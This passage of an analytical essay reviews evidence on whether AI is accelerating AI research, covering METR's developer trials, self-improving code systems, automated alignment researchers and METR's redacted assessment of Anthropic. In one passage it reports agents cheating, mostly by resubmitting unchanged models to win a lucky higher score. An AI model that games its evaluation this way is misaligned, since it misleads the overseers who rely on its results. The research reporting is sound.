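METR has also measured how much AI helps human developers. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), 16 developers completed 246 tasks in projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The researchers randomly decided whether AI tools were allowed on each task. When they were, developers mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The developers expected AI to save 24% of their time and afterwards thought it had saved 20%, but tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%).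 The slowdown was measured with tools that are now out of date, but the developers' misjudgement is still relevant because many estimates of AI's effect on research rely on staff's self-reports.

A second trial began in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. With AI, tasks took 18% less time for the returning developers and 4% less for the newcomers, but both confidence intervals extend to a 9% slowdown. METR (2026) considers these figures unreliable and thinks they probably understate the speedup, partly because developers' growing dependence on AI affected who took part and which tasks they submitted. Some developers refused to join because they would have had to do half their tasks without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI, and one described avoiding issues that would take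 two hours with AI but 20 without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put off others.

Surveys are easier to run, but they rely on people's own estimates of AI's effect, which can be inaccurate. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. METR's staff gave lower estimates of AI's effect on the value of their work than any other group, perhaps because they were thinking of the first trial.

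### Programs that improve programs

Some systems search for better code without human intervention. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) list several in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, including AlphaEvolve, which uses evolutionary search to build new programs from those that score well.

The Darwin Gödel Machine, by Jenny Zhang and colleagues, comes closer to literal self-improvement because the program being revised is itself a coding agent. The system keeps a branching archive of agents that modify their own code and retains new versions based on their scores on programming benchmarks. A benchmark score is far easier to obtain than the proofs that Schmidhuber's Gödel machine required, but it shows only that the change helped on the benchmark.

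Andrej Karpathy released autoresearch in March 2026. It has an AI agent edit the training code of a small language model, train the model for five minutes on a single GPU (the type of chip that does most AI training), and check whether the model now predicts text better. The agent can run up to 12 trials an hour. It may change the architecture, the batch size or anything else in the code file, while a person writes its general instructions in a separate file. The company Weco applied a similar loop to the research tools themselves in a system called AIDE², which it announced as "the first evidence of recursive self-improvement".

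| System | What changes | What stays fixed | Who chose the measure of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve | Candidate algorithms and programs | The procedure that tests and selects them | People, who wrote a scorer for each problem |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The coding agent's own code | The underlying language model and parts of the search process | Its designers, who picked two programming benchmarks |
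| Autoresearch | The training code of a small model | The five-minute limit and the evaluation | Karpathy, who picked a measure of how well the model predicts text |
| AIDE² | The tools and instructions of an automated experiment loop | The outer loop that tests each change | Weco, which picked separate benchmarks |

None of these systems can change its own measure of success. If a benchmark stopped reflecting what people wanted, the system would keep optimizing for it. Strategic self-improvement would include choosing and replacing such measures, but people did that in all four cases.

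### Making training faster

Anthropic runs the same test whenever it releases a model. The model receives code that trains a small AI model and must make it run as fast as possible while still passing fixed correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. According to Anthropic, a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

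The gain rose from 3-fold to 52-fold in 11 months, which is about four doublings, but extending that trend would be risky. Anthropic advises against relying on the absolute numbers, which depend on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves. A 52-fold gain here doesn't mean a 52-fold gain in training real models. Anthropic also gives no human result beyond eight hours. The experts in RE-Bench overtook the agents when both had more time, so a longer human attempt would be the most useful comparison.

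Agents do much worse on code that people have already optimised heavily. The NanoGPT speedrun is a public competition to train a 124-million-parameter language model to a set quality as fast as possible on eight GPUs. METR (2026) reviewed all 77 records and found that contributors cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes between May 2024 and March 2026, a factor of 31.

In July METR reported on six agent runs that started from one of the latest records. It compared agents with people by their "expenditure horizon", the budget at which both achieve the same improvement. Agents are better value only below that budget. Two prolific contributors suggested that a 1% speedup takes a person about 16 hours, which METR prices at roughly $2,500. METR spent more than $10,000 on the runs and put the agents' horizons between zero and $3,000. People would make training about 1.2% faster for $3,000,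 so the best agents lost their advantage at around that point. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 vanished when METR repeated the measurements, but GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real gains. The estimate of human cost is rough, but METR thinks changing it would have relatively little effect on the size of the improvement at which agents lose their advantage.

In both tests, the goal is faster training and a program measures the result, but one produced a 52-fold speedup and the other an advantage of about 1%. Automatic scoring makes a task suitable for agents, but how much they achieve also depends on how much room for improvement people have left.

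Newer models have gone further in a version of the speedrun that counts training steps instead of seconds. In *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), by the AI company Prime Intellect, two agents ran about 10,000 trials over two weeks and reached 2,930 steps, 2% below the human baseline of 2,990. The latest human claim is 2,600 steps. For *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, the company started 18 models from 3,290 steps without internet access. Claude Fable 5 reached 2,726 after nearly nine days, closing 82% of the gap to the human claim. Claude Opus 4.8 closed 39% and GPT-5.5 closed 8%. These are each model's best results, and the company gave promising runs extra time. None of the 153 runs produced a fundamentally new method.

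The models mostly found the same ideas but differed in how they handled evidence. Weaker models dropped an idea after one failed run, or treated a crash from their own bug as evidence against it. Stronger models repeated borderline tests and went back to rejected ideas after other parts of the recipe had changed. Handling evidence well is part of research judgement, and it has evidently improved on a task whose goal people had set.

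### Automated researchers with a fixed target

The April 2026 project in which Anthropic's agents designed every experiment also had a measurable goal. It studied whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, and the goal was to close the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and that of the strong model after training on correct answers. Two researchers closed about 23% of this gap in roughly a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 combined hours, using about $18,000 of computing. However, the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-size models.

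Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tried a similar approach on ten known faults of language models. These include deception, agreeing with a user's mistaken beliefs, and giving in to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's safeguards. For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent read the literature and the other agents' results, proposed a training method, and used it to train a small model for about 30 minutes. A separate program then scored the trained model on three to five benchmarks. For each one, it calculated

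closed = (score − baseline) / (optimum − baseline)

which is the share of the distance from the untrained model to a perfect score. The overall result is the geometric mean of these shares. Closing 80% of the gap on one benchmark and 20% on another therefore earns 40%, where an ordinary average would give 50%, and a method that makes no progress on one benchmark scores zero. The agents never saw the test questions, and methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities didn't count.

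For all ten faults, the top method also improved the model on a further benchmark that the agents had no information about. Chen and colleagues then compared the agents with 28 researchers, who had worked in AI safety for 2.5 years on average and proposed methods for seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human proposal on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. But the comparison favours the agents, because the researchers had at most eight hours and couldn't test or revise their ideas. The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 attempts, which makes it look better than it really is when measurements are noisy.

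Chen and colleagues also tested whether agents need people to suggest a research direction. They started 30 runs from a human researcher's idea and let the agents choose their own direction in another 30. Both sets of runs reached similar scores, so the agents didn't need people to suggest a method. People had still picked the faults, chosen the benchmarks and decided what counted as cheating. The rules on cheating were necessary, because a monitor found it in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged model so that chance might give it a higher score.

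The study also includes an experiment that resembles one turn of a self-improvement loop. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model, and tested over 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best solution scored 65% on an audit of the ten faults, close to the finished Opus 4.8's 72%. But the early version had already received some safety training, and the experiment aimed to improve Opus's behaviour and did not make it better at building the next model.

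### Research papers judged by experts

Kirgis and colleagues wanted to test research that can't be scored automatically. AI-written papers had already gone through blind peer review, and one of three by the system AI Scientist-v2 scored above a 2025 workshop's acceptance threshold. But peer review is inconsistent, and two committees at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, disagreed on about a quarter of the papers they both reviewed. Developers can also cheaply generate many papers, submit them all, and report only the acceptances.

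Their alternative is a "shadow evaluation", in which an agent works on the central question of an unpublished paper and the paper's authors review the result. They used two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026, one about controlling the personality traits of language models by changing their weights, and one about detecting when a model that makes predictions from tables of data has become unreliable on new data. For each paper, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and GPUs for its experiments. On a scale of one to six, the papers' authors gave the results a two and a one, both clear rejections.

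The agents handled the engineering well, although nine of the 11 collaborators who answered a survey beforehand had expected them to get stuck in technical errors. The agents reviewed the literature, repaired crashing GPU servers and ran hundreds of experiments. Their first hypotheses resembled the authors' early ideas, but the agents abandoned these after small, weak tests. In the personality project, the agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. In the other project, the agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours, then wrote a paper arguing that no detector of this kind could exist. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

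AI reviewers raised many of the objections that the human experts later made, and the agents' own review tool never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of starting again.

Kirgis and colleagues also asked Claude Fable 5 to improve the scaffold after some trial runs. The model made broad changes based on a single run, and none of them seemed to solve the basic problems. Weco reports that AIDE² does this sort of job successfully, with benchmarks to test each change.

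The sample was only two papers, and the reviewers knew that an AI had done the work and had already answered the same questions in their own way. The core team discloses that some of its members are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. A rerun of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software failed in similar ways, which makes it less likely that the choice of model or agent software explains the result. That agent managed its budget differently, spending all $3,000 in just over two days.

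### How far automatic scoring explains the results

The main experiments by Chen and colleagues and by Kirgis and colleagues both used Opus 4.8. In Chen's experiments, the model had benchmark scores to improve and outdid researchers' proposals within hours. Kirgis's experiments had no such benchmarks, and the model couldn't produce an acceptable paper in six days. These results fit the idea that automatic scoring explains the difference, but the experiments also set different standards. Chen's agents had to beat a proposal that someone wrote in a day, while Kirgis's agents had to match research that had taken teams months. A fair test would keep the standard the same and remove only the automatic scoring.

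Anthropic has measured one kind of research judgement more directly. It collected 129 moments in which a researcher working with Claude had taken an unproductive detour. It showed models the work up to that point and asked them for the next step. Another Claude, which could see how the session ended, compared each suggestion with what the researcher had done. Opus 4.5's suggestion was better in 51% of cases, and Mythos Preview's, about five months later, was better in 64%. The sample favoured the models, because Anthropic picked moments where the researcher's choice left room for improvement. On 127 moments where the researcher had chosen well, the models did better only about 20% of the time. The rise from 51% to 64% is some evidence that this kind of judgement is improving, but the difference is only about 17 moments, an AI graded them, and the decisions were small ones within projects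 that people had chosen.

AI could also provide the automatic scoring that research lacks. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that a reliable AI reviewer could drive quick progress, because developers could train research agents on its verdicts. Their experiment can't show whether such a reviewer exists. Both papers in it deserved rejection, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have been right both times.

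*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that alignment research includes many loosely defined tasks that are hard to supervise. Automated work on these tasks could look convincing and still contain errors that neither people nor AI agents notice. Research on making models more capable is easier to check, because researchers can eventually measure whether the next model performs better. AI may therefore be able to take over capability research before anyone can trust it with alignment research.

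### Implications for a date

An early date is more plausible if most AI progress comes from work that a program can score. The NanoGPT records offer some evidence that it does. METR sorted them by how original the idea was and found that shallow and moderate ideas produced a speedup of about 21 times, which deeper ideas multiplied by about 1.5 to reach the total of 31. This agrees with Anthropic's view that progress is mostly incremental. But one of the deeper ideas, a training method called Muon, was later used in large models such as Kimi K2, whereas tricks that help only small models are unlikely to transfer. The records also contain only successes, so they don't show how much judgement people needed to avoid bad ideas.

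The scoring must also be quick and inexpensive. Chen's agents trained for half an hour per attempt, so one agent could fit at most 96 attempts into 48 hours. If each attempt took a week, 96 attempts in sequence would take almost two years. METR notes that the effect of some changes to a frontier model may be unclear until a company has spent millions of dollars on training. Companies can test such changes on small models first, but somebody has to judge whether the result will hold at full size.

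Together, the experiments support early dates for milestones like the automated coder, which mostly involve carrying out work that someone else has specified. They don't provide a date for strategic self-improvement. Forecasting it would require a trend in open-ended research, and the two shadow evaluations amount to a single observation from mid-2026. The failure in those evaluations isn't strong evidence for a late date either, because models have since improved. Fable 5 closed twice as much of the speedrun gap as Opus 4.8, and Kirgis and colleagues couldn't use it for the research itself because Anthropic had restricted its abilities in frontier AI research. But METR's staff found no useful work among the evaluations that newer models designed for its November report.

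Repeating shadow evaluations with each new model would give forecasters the trend they lack. An accepted paper would be a good reason to forecast earlier dates, and so would agents whose returns no longer diminish faster than people's as budgets grow. With such agents, METR points out, the two cost curves would never cross, and if this held throughout frontier AI research, the research would be automated by many definitions. People could still have chosen what the agents were trying to improve.

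## Measurements from inside the AI companies

These experiments test agents on problems that researchers prepared, so they don't show whether an AI company now improves its models faster than it used to, as it must if AI is speeding up its own development. Only the companies have the data needed to answer that. The closest outside look at such data is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, and that the company's use of AI had probably caused most of the speed-up. Anthropic removed much of the supporting evidence before publication, so readers can only partly check these conclusions.

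### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR staff worked with Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published their findings on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for data analysis. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed that person's work.

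Zvi reproduces METR's summary of the data it could see, which included test scores for unreleased models, figures on algorithmic efficiency and training compute, headcount, the volume of code, spending on agents, and Anthropic's internal surveys of its staff. METR also interviewed about 15 key employees. The agreed scope of the interviews was wide but excluded especially sensitive topics. Anthropic withheld relevant information in a few cases. Before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between capabilities and safety.

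In exchange for this access, Anthropic could redact any non-public information. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on it. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

The main result is a judgement by most of the METR staff on the project, who still disagree among themselves. They think Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks in October 2026 at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. They would not be surprised if it were closer to 1.3 or 3 times that rate.

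METR writes in its report, reprinted in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, that a marked acceleration would be surprising in advance because returns to research diminish and progress depends on growing computing power. To overcome these limits, a company would probably need a remarkable increase in something else. Zvi recalls that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. The evaluators' findings therefore don't seem to simply reflect what they expected.

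### Estimating a change of slope

The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch's capabilities index. An analyst plots the models' scores against time and asks whether the line became steeper. A simple way to do this is to fit two straight lines that meet at a date T:

score(t) = a + b·t + c·max(0, t − T)

The index rises by b points a year before T and by b + c points a year after it. The acceleration is the ratio (b + c)/b, so a value of 1 means no change. With T set at October 2025, METR estimates the ratio at 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), which means Anthropic gained in one year about what would previously have taken it two. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026), a commenter on the forum LessWrong, gives the recent trend as 29 points a year, which implies about 15 points a year before T.

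The confidence interval accounts for the scatter of the scores around the fitted lines, but not for the analyst's choices about which models to include, where to put the bend and what shape to fit. Bot Mutiny reports that the estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 when METR varied such choices. An estimate of 1.1 would mean almost no acceleration, so the interval alone makes the result look more certain than it is.

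Measurements of how much AI speeds up AI development depend heavily on whether they include models the public has never used. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three such models, code-named Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training between July and October 2026. The system card for Claude Haiku 5.5, in which Anthropic describes its tests of that model, had put the acceleration at 1.7. METR's figure is higher because it included newer, unreleased models, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains.

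Unreleased models also make dating harder, because the comparison works only if every model has the same kind of date. A public model comes out some time after its training ends. If an analyst dated the old models by release and the new ones by the end of training, 15 months of progress could appear to fit into 12, and the slope would be a quarter too steep.

METR's estimate falls to 1.4 when it includes models from all developers. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later rise, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. Only the first explanation would be a reason to lower the estimate for Anthropic. Either way, 1.4 is the better figure for a forecast about the whole field, and even that is more than Epoch's public index shows. Epoch's 14 points a year are close to Anthropic's old rate and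 to half its new one, although the two indices may not have exactly the same scale.

A more specific objection is that one large jump in the middle of a short series can look like a steeper slope, and Mythos Preview was unusually strong. dprkay redrew METR's graph in several ways and expected to find a substantial jump at Mythos followed by a moderate acceleration. dprkay thinks METR has refuted the idea that there was only a jump, but the data also fit a jump combined with a slope 1.63 times the earlier one. If the earlier slope was 15 points a year, the index would now be rising by about 25 points a year instead of 29. The acceleration would still be real, but part of the past year's gain would come from a single event that may not happen again.

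dprkay also noticed that Model 2 and an early version of Model 3 have the same dates as public models, and takes them to be different versions of the same underlying models. If so, each pair counts as little more than one observation, and the recent slope rests on fewer independent points than the graph suggests.

More data can settle some of this. In its April 2026 study of acceleration, Epoch AI fitted several candidate curves to part of the historical data and compared how well each predicted the scores it had held back. The same test would work here because the candidates' predictions soon diverge. Over two years, the total increase would be 58 points at 29 points a year, 50 at 25 points a year, and 30 at the old rate.

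Lewis's objection that index points need not represent equal amounts of improvement applies directly to a ratio of slopes, and new scores can't fix that. If recent points were easier to gain than earlier ones, gaining twice as many points a year would mean less than twice the progress. METR also warns that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, which leaves fewer questions that can distinguish the newest models.

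### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

It is harder to identify what caused a change in a trend than to detect the change. METR's trials with software developers included tasks done without AI for comparison, but Anthropic has no comparable company that worked without Claude over the same year.

METR therefore has to rule out causes other than AI. It is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't produce the acceleration, because Anthropic's computing power was already growing and that growth didn't speed up enough to explain it. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* summarises METR's view that a hiring spree, a large new source of data or a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration but can't explain why it has lasted. METR thinks that causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025 and that AI's share has grown since. For October 2026,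 it guesses, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

The 80% applies only to the increase in Anthropic's speed. If the old pace is 1 and the new pace is 2, AI would supply 0.8 of the increase. Without AI the company would be moving at 1.2 times its old pace, so AI multiplies its speed by 2/1.2, or about 1.7. If AI were responsible for only half of the increase, the multiplier would be 2/1.5, or about 1.3. A forecast of how AI speeds up its own development should start from this multiplier, which is smaller and less certain than the doubling in the headlines.

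In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) argues that if AI's help explains little of the recent acceleration, other causes must explain more of it. He thinks some of the progress came from AI becoming easier to improve, for instance through reinforcement learning, and would have happened without any increase in research effort. The cause matters for forecast dates because gains from a new training method can run out, as the forum post on time horizons expected of reinforcement learning, while help from AI should grow as the models improve, unless something else holds the research back.

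METR looked for such obstacles and found no evidence of a significant one in the next 12 months, whether in algorithms, training compute, compute for experiments, or data. It isn't confident in this finding, because its understanding of the obstacles changed several times as it received more detailed information. Anthropic redacted the details. The finding also doesn't show that the speed-up can sustain itself, which is a question for mathematical models.

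Interviewees told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people, and less through fully autonomous contributions. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described "signs of life" there. The doubling is therefore evidence of a weak loop of recursive improvement, and it shows that such a loop can have a large effect before AI takes over deciding what to improve.

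METR lists reasons why its estimate could be wrong in either direction. It may have given too little weight to signs that some growth rates have recently risen again, or to further automation of research tasks. AECI has also sometimes grown more slowly than AI's effects in the real world. In the other direction, factors other than AI may have contributed more than METR thinks, and Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make an ordinary pace afterwards look fast. AECI also concentrates on tasks whose results are easy to verify, which is the most serious concern for forecasts of strategic self-improvement, given how badly agents did in the shadow evaluations.

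### Staff polls and lines of code

In informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees using the company's most capable internal model estimated, on average, that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. According to The Indian Express, this was double the figure staff had given a few months earlier for Claude Mythos 5.

METR treats the polls as very weak evidence. According to Infobae, this is because people answered with little effort and because individual gains do not necessarily make the whole company faster. The developers' misjudgement in METR's first trial is a good reason to distrust such quick answers. The people using the newest internal model may also be those whose work suits it best.

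Even an accurate answer of 12 could go with a company that is only twice as fast. Suppose that AI makes a share p of the work 12 times as fast and leaves the rest as it was. The overall speed is then

1 / ((1 − p) + p/12)

which equals 2 when p is about 55%. The other 45% might be waiting for training runs to finish, or deciding what to do with their results. The polls and METR's estimate don't contradict each other, but the polls could equally well go with a company speed-up of 1.3 or 5, so they do little to confirm it.

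Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as many lines of code a day into the company's shared software in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The amount had been constant from 2021 to 2024. It began to rise in 2025, when Claude started running code instead of only suggesting it, and rose faster in 2026, when models began to work alone for longer. Anthropic calls the eightfold rise "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

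Anthropic also said in *When AI builds itself* that Claude wrote more than 80% of the company's merged code in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. The two figures are consistent, since an eightfold total would put Claude's share at 87.5% if engineers still wrote as much by hand as in 2024. But Claude's share of the code is a poor measure of speed, because Claude could write all of it without the company moving any faster if engineers spent the time they saved checking its work.

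Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, tried to estimate the amount of research from the amount of code. He assumed that each line is as good and as concise as before 2025 and applied standard economic models. All of them gave an uplift of more than two, meaning that researchers work more than twice as fast with coding agents as without them. He presents this as his own opinion, and others at METR disagree with it.

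A simplified version shows why the assumption about quality matters so much. Let research output be

output = C^s × W^(1 − s)

where C is the amount of useful code, W is all other research work and s is the importance of code. If code grows eightfold, W stays the same and s is one third, output doubles. If half of the new code is padding, C grows only fourfold and output rises by about 60%. With s at one half, the eightfold increase would raise output by a factor of 2.8. None of these values is unreasonable, so counting lines can't distinguish a modest uplift from a large one. It also leaves out computing power, which limits how many experiments the faster researchers can run.

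### Measures of how much work AI leads

Counting code doesn't measure the change that matters most for self-improvement, the shift from helping with research to running it. In September 2026, Anthropic introduced an automation index to measure this shift in a post on measuring the pace of AI development. It estimated that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervise this work. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so an error in how Claude rates its own role would affect the whole series.

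The share rose from under 1% to 26% in six months. Zvi quotes Benjamin Todd, who takes the data to suggest that Claude will lead Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027, and that the research could plausibly be almost fully automated by the end of that year. Such forecasts depend heavily on the shape of the growth curve. A straight line starting at 1% reaches 90% in late 2027, while an S-shaped curve, which grows fastest around the middle, reaches 90% as early as the beginning of 2027. The share could also level off well below 90% if the remaining work is harder to hand over than the first 26% was. Two published values aren't enough to tell which of these will happen.

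The 26% share and METR's finding that the speed-up comes mainly from assistance can both be true, because an agent can lead many supervised projects while people still do the most important work on the next model. The index would be more useful for forecasting autonomous self-improvement if Anthropic broke it down by project importance, since Claude could lead 90% of all projects but none of those that determine how good the next model is.

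OpenAI has made a comparable claim, based on its own measurements, that it has built its automated research intern. It disclosed in the announcement that agents had needed human intervention in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks they completed successfully, as Help Net Security reported in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). In OpenAI's later data, the success rate on tasks of that length was 35% in October. If more than half of those successes still involved human help, agents were finishing fewer than 18% of the tasks alone.

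This is compatible with OpenAI's definition of an intern but is a long way from research without people. The company has said it is "making strong progress" toward its automated AI researcher, due in March 2028. To get from an intern to that goal in 18 months, agents would have to become much more reliable at tasks that take several hours and also take on much longer ones.

Google's figures on real tasks cover a single period, so they don't show a trend. Anthropic has published trends but less about ordinary tasks. Naam says in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that he made little use of Anthropic's data because the company had released none as detailed as OpenAI's. So outsiders can't yet compare the three companies on one measure. It would help most if Anthropic published success rates by task length and OpenAI published an estimate of its overall acceleration. Outsiders could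 then see whether a company can double its pace while its agents still fail at most tasks that take a person half a day.

### The redacted evidence

METR published a table of the evidence it had seen but couldn't describe. It covers important intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details about bottlenecks and forecasts. A reader would need these to check the 80% figure or the finding about bottlenecks. METR says that the public must rely on its judgement far more than is ideal. It also says that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. Publishing everything would have let other people join the debate, but would not have settled it.

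Critics have objected more to the redactions than to the conclusion. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, complains that the public got the verdict without the evidence. dprkay felt that the trend lines on METR's graph pushed readers toward one interpretation of data they could have interpreted themselves, but accepts that METR was free to show little else. Zvi wanted fewer redactions and supports journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic. He also reads METR as implying that the unpublished case is stronger than the published one. That may be true, but outsiders can rely on it only as far as they trust METR.

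Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic who leads much of its safety work, replied on the day of publication. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) includes his full reply. He writes that METR had complete independence and that many of its conclusions match his own, although it is "hard to say exactly how much" AI speeds up the research. He accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. Anthropic made them because the details are commercially sensitive and explaining what drives the speed-up could show others how to go faster, which would worsen the risks that worry METR.

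The roadmap argument is reasonable for details of training methods. It is less convincing for a summary such as the share of the acceleration that METR assigned to each cause, because competitors would learn little from it about how to copy the acceleration. McCandlish calls the decision a trade-off that Anthropic is still assessing. He promised that in the coming weeks the company would publish its own analysis of the speed of progress, including where it stands under its Responsible Scaling Policy.

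Anthropic has incentives both to report rapid progress and to avoid reporting it. The company was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, and rapid progress is attractive to investors. But admitting to a doubled pace brings obligations, because Anthropic has said that by the time the pace doubles it will have taken specific steps to make its models harder to steal and to monitor its own AI development. METR has an incentive not to criticise redactions, and acknowledges that doing so could lose it access to companies in future.

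### Earlier findings that seem to disagree

METR and Anthropic had both published more reassuring assessments earlier in 2026. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report in May. In November it published a companion to the main study, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers Anthropic's August risk report. The system card for Claude Opus 5.5 came out between METR's two reviews.

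| Assessment | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| METR's May review | Could Claude Opus 4.6, or a weaker Anthropic model, cause a catastrophe by automating research in any field? | The risk is very low, but Anthropic's evidence doesn't establish this. |
| Anthropic's August risk report, public version | How much does AI speed up Anthropic's research? | Significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". |
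| Opus 5.5 system card, September | How much has progress sped up? | At least 1.5 times. |
| METR's companion review, November | How risky were the models of 15 July, and had they crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold? | Catastrophic risk was low, but they had plausibly crossed the threshold. |
| METR's main study, November | How fast was Anthropic improving its models in October? | About twice as fast as before. |

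The May review concerned an older model and a more extreme outcome than the November study, so the two don't conflict. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* states that its claims don't extend to Mythos Preview. METR was also already dissatisfied with Anthropic's argument, because the February report relied on a staff survey with a small sample and overly coarse questions, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion if that report had been the only evidence. It accepted the conclusion because its own tests supported it and there was no public sign that Opus 4.6 had automated a key field.

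In May, METR objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility of substantial acceleration well before full automation. Six months later, it concluded that such acceleration was happening.

Anthropic's August statement is harder to reconcile with the November result, partly because of its wording. Brinsa compares the public text with the private version that METR read. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and the company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The data had therefore not changed much between August and November. Anthropic had reported that its estimate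 was below two, although the uncertainty was far larger than the gap between the estimate and two.

The estimates of 1.5, 1.7 and 1.9 are also compatible as measurements, since all three lie within METR's interval and "at least 1.5" does not exclude 1.7 or 1.9. The later estimates are higher and include newer models, which might mean that the acceleration is growing, but the rise could also come from adding a few high scores to a short series.

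METR's study doesn't directly show whether Anthropic has crossed its own threshold of two years' progress in one, because the two use different baselines. Anthropic compares the current pace with the average from 2018 to 2024, while METR compares it with March 2024 to October 2025. If progress was already faster in METR's base period, as Epoch's index suggests for the field, a doubling from that period is more than a doubling from Anthropic's baseline. But the threshold concerns acceleration caused by AI, and at METR's 80% share, AI multiplied the pace by about 1.7, short of a doubling. METR's Ajeya Cotra, whom Zvi quotes, reads the study and Anthropic's policy as meaning that the company has already crossed the threshold. Her reading is plausible, but it depends on the choice of baseline and on how one treats causes other than AI.

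### What a doubled pace does to a date

A forecast of "5 to 15 years" could mean 5 to 15 years of progress at the pace people were used to. At twice that pace, the same progress would take two and a half to seven and a half years, which counted from October 2026 gives a range of 2029 to 2034. The range would be 2030 to 2038 at 1.3 times the old pace, and 2028 to 2031 at three times the old pace. METR's uncertainty about the pace therefore shifts the early end of the range by about two years and the late end by about seven.

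This adjustment applies only to forecasts that assumed the old pace. Extrapolations of the time horizon with a four-month doubling time already use results from 2026, so halving the remaining time again would count the same acceleration twice. The adjustment also applies one company's rate to the whole field. METR's estimate for the field is 1.4, which would change the range to roughly 2030 to 2037. All these dates assume that the pace stays constant. They are too late if each generation of models makes the next arrive faster, and too early if the extra speed came mostly from a training method that is running out.

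## Mathematical models of AI speeding up its own development

METR thinks AI has sped up Anthropic's progress, but that doesn't settle whether the speedup will grow, last or run out. Better AI does more research, but research gets harder as the easy ideas are used up. In 1995 the economist Charles Jones published a model of these opposing effects for technology in general, and several groups have since adapted it to AI. Their models show clearly what would make progress accelerate by itself, but they are much less useful for predicting dates because nobody has measured the most important numbers well.

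### The basic model

Let A be the level of AI software, so that A doubles when training a model to a fixed standard takes half as much computing. Let E be research effort. The model is

growth rate of A = k × E^λ × A^(−β)

where k is a constant. The exponent λ sets how much extra effort helps. At λ = 1, twice the effort gives twice the speed, and below 1, researchers partly duplicate each other's work. The exponent β sets how fast ideas become harder to find. At β = 1, each doubling of A halves the speed unless something makes up for it.

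As long as people do the research, E grows only as fast as companies hire. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites studies of industries from agriculture to semiconductors in which steady progress required ever more research effort.

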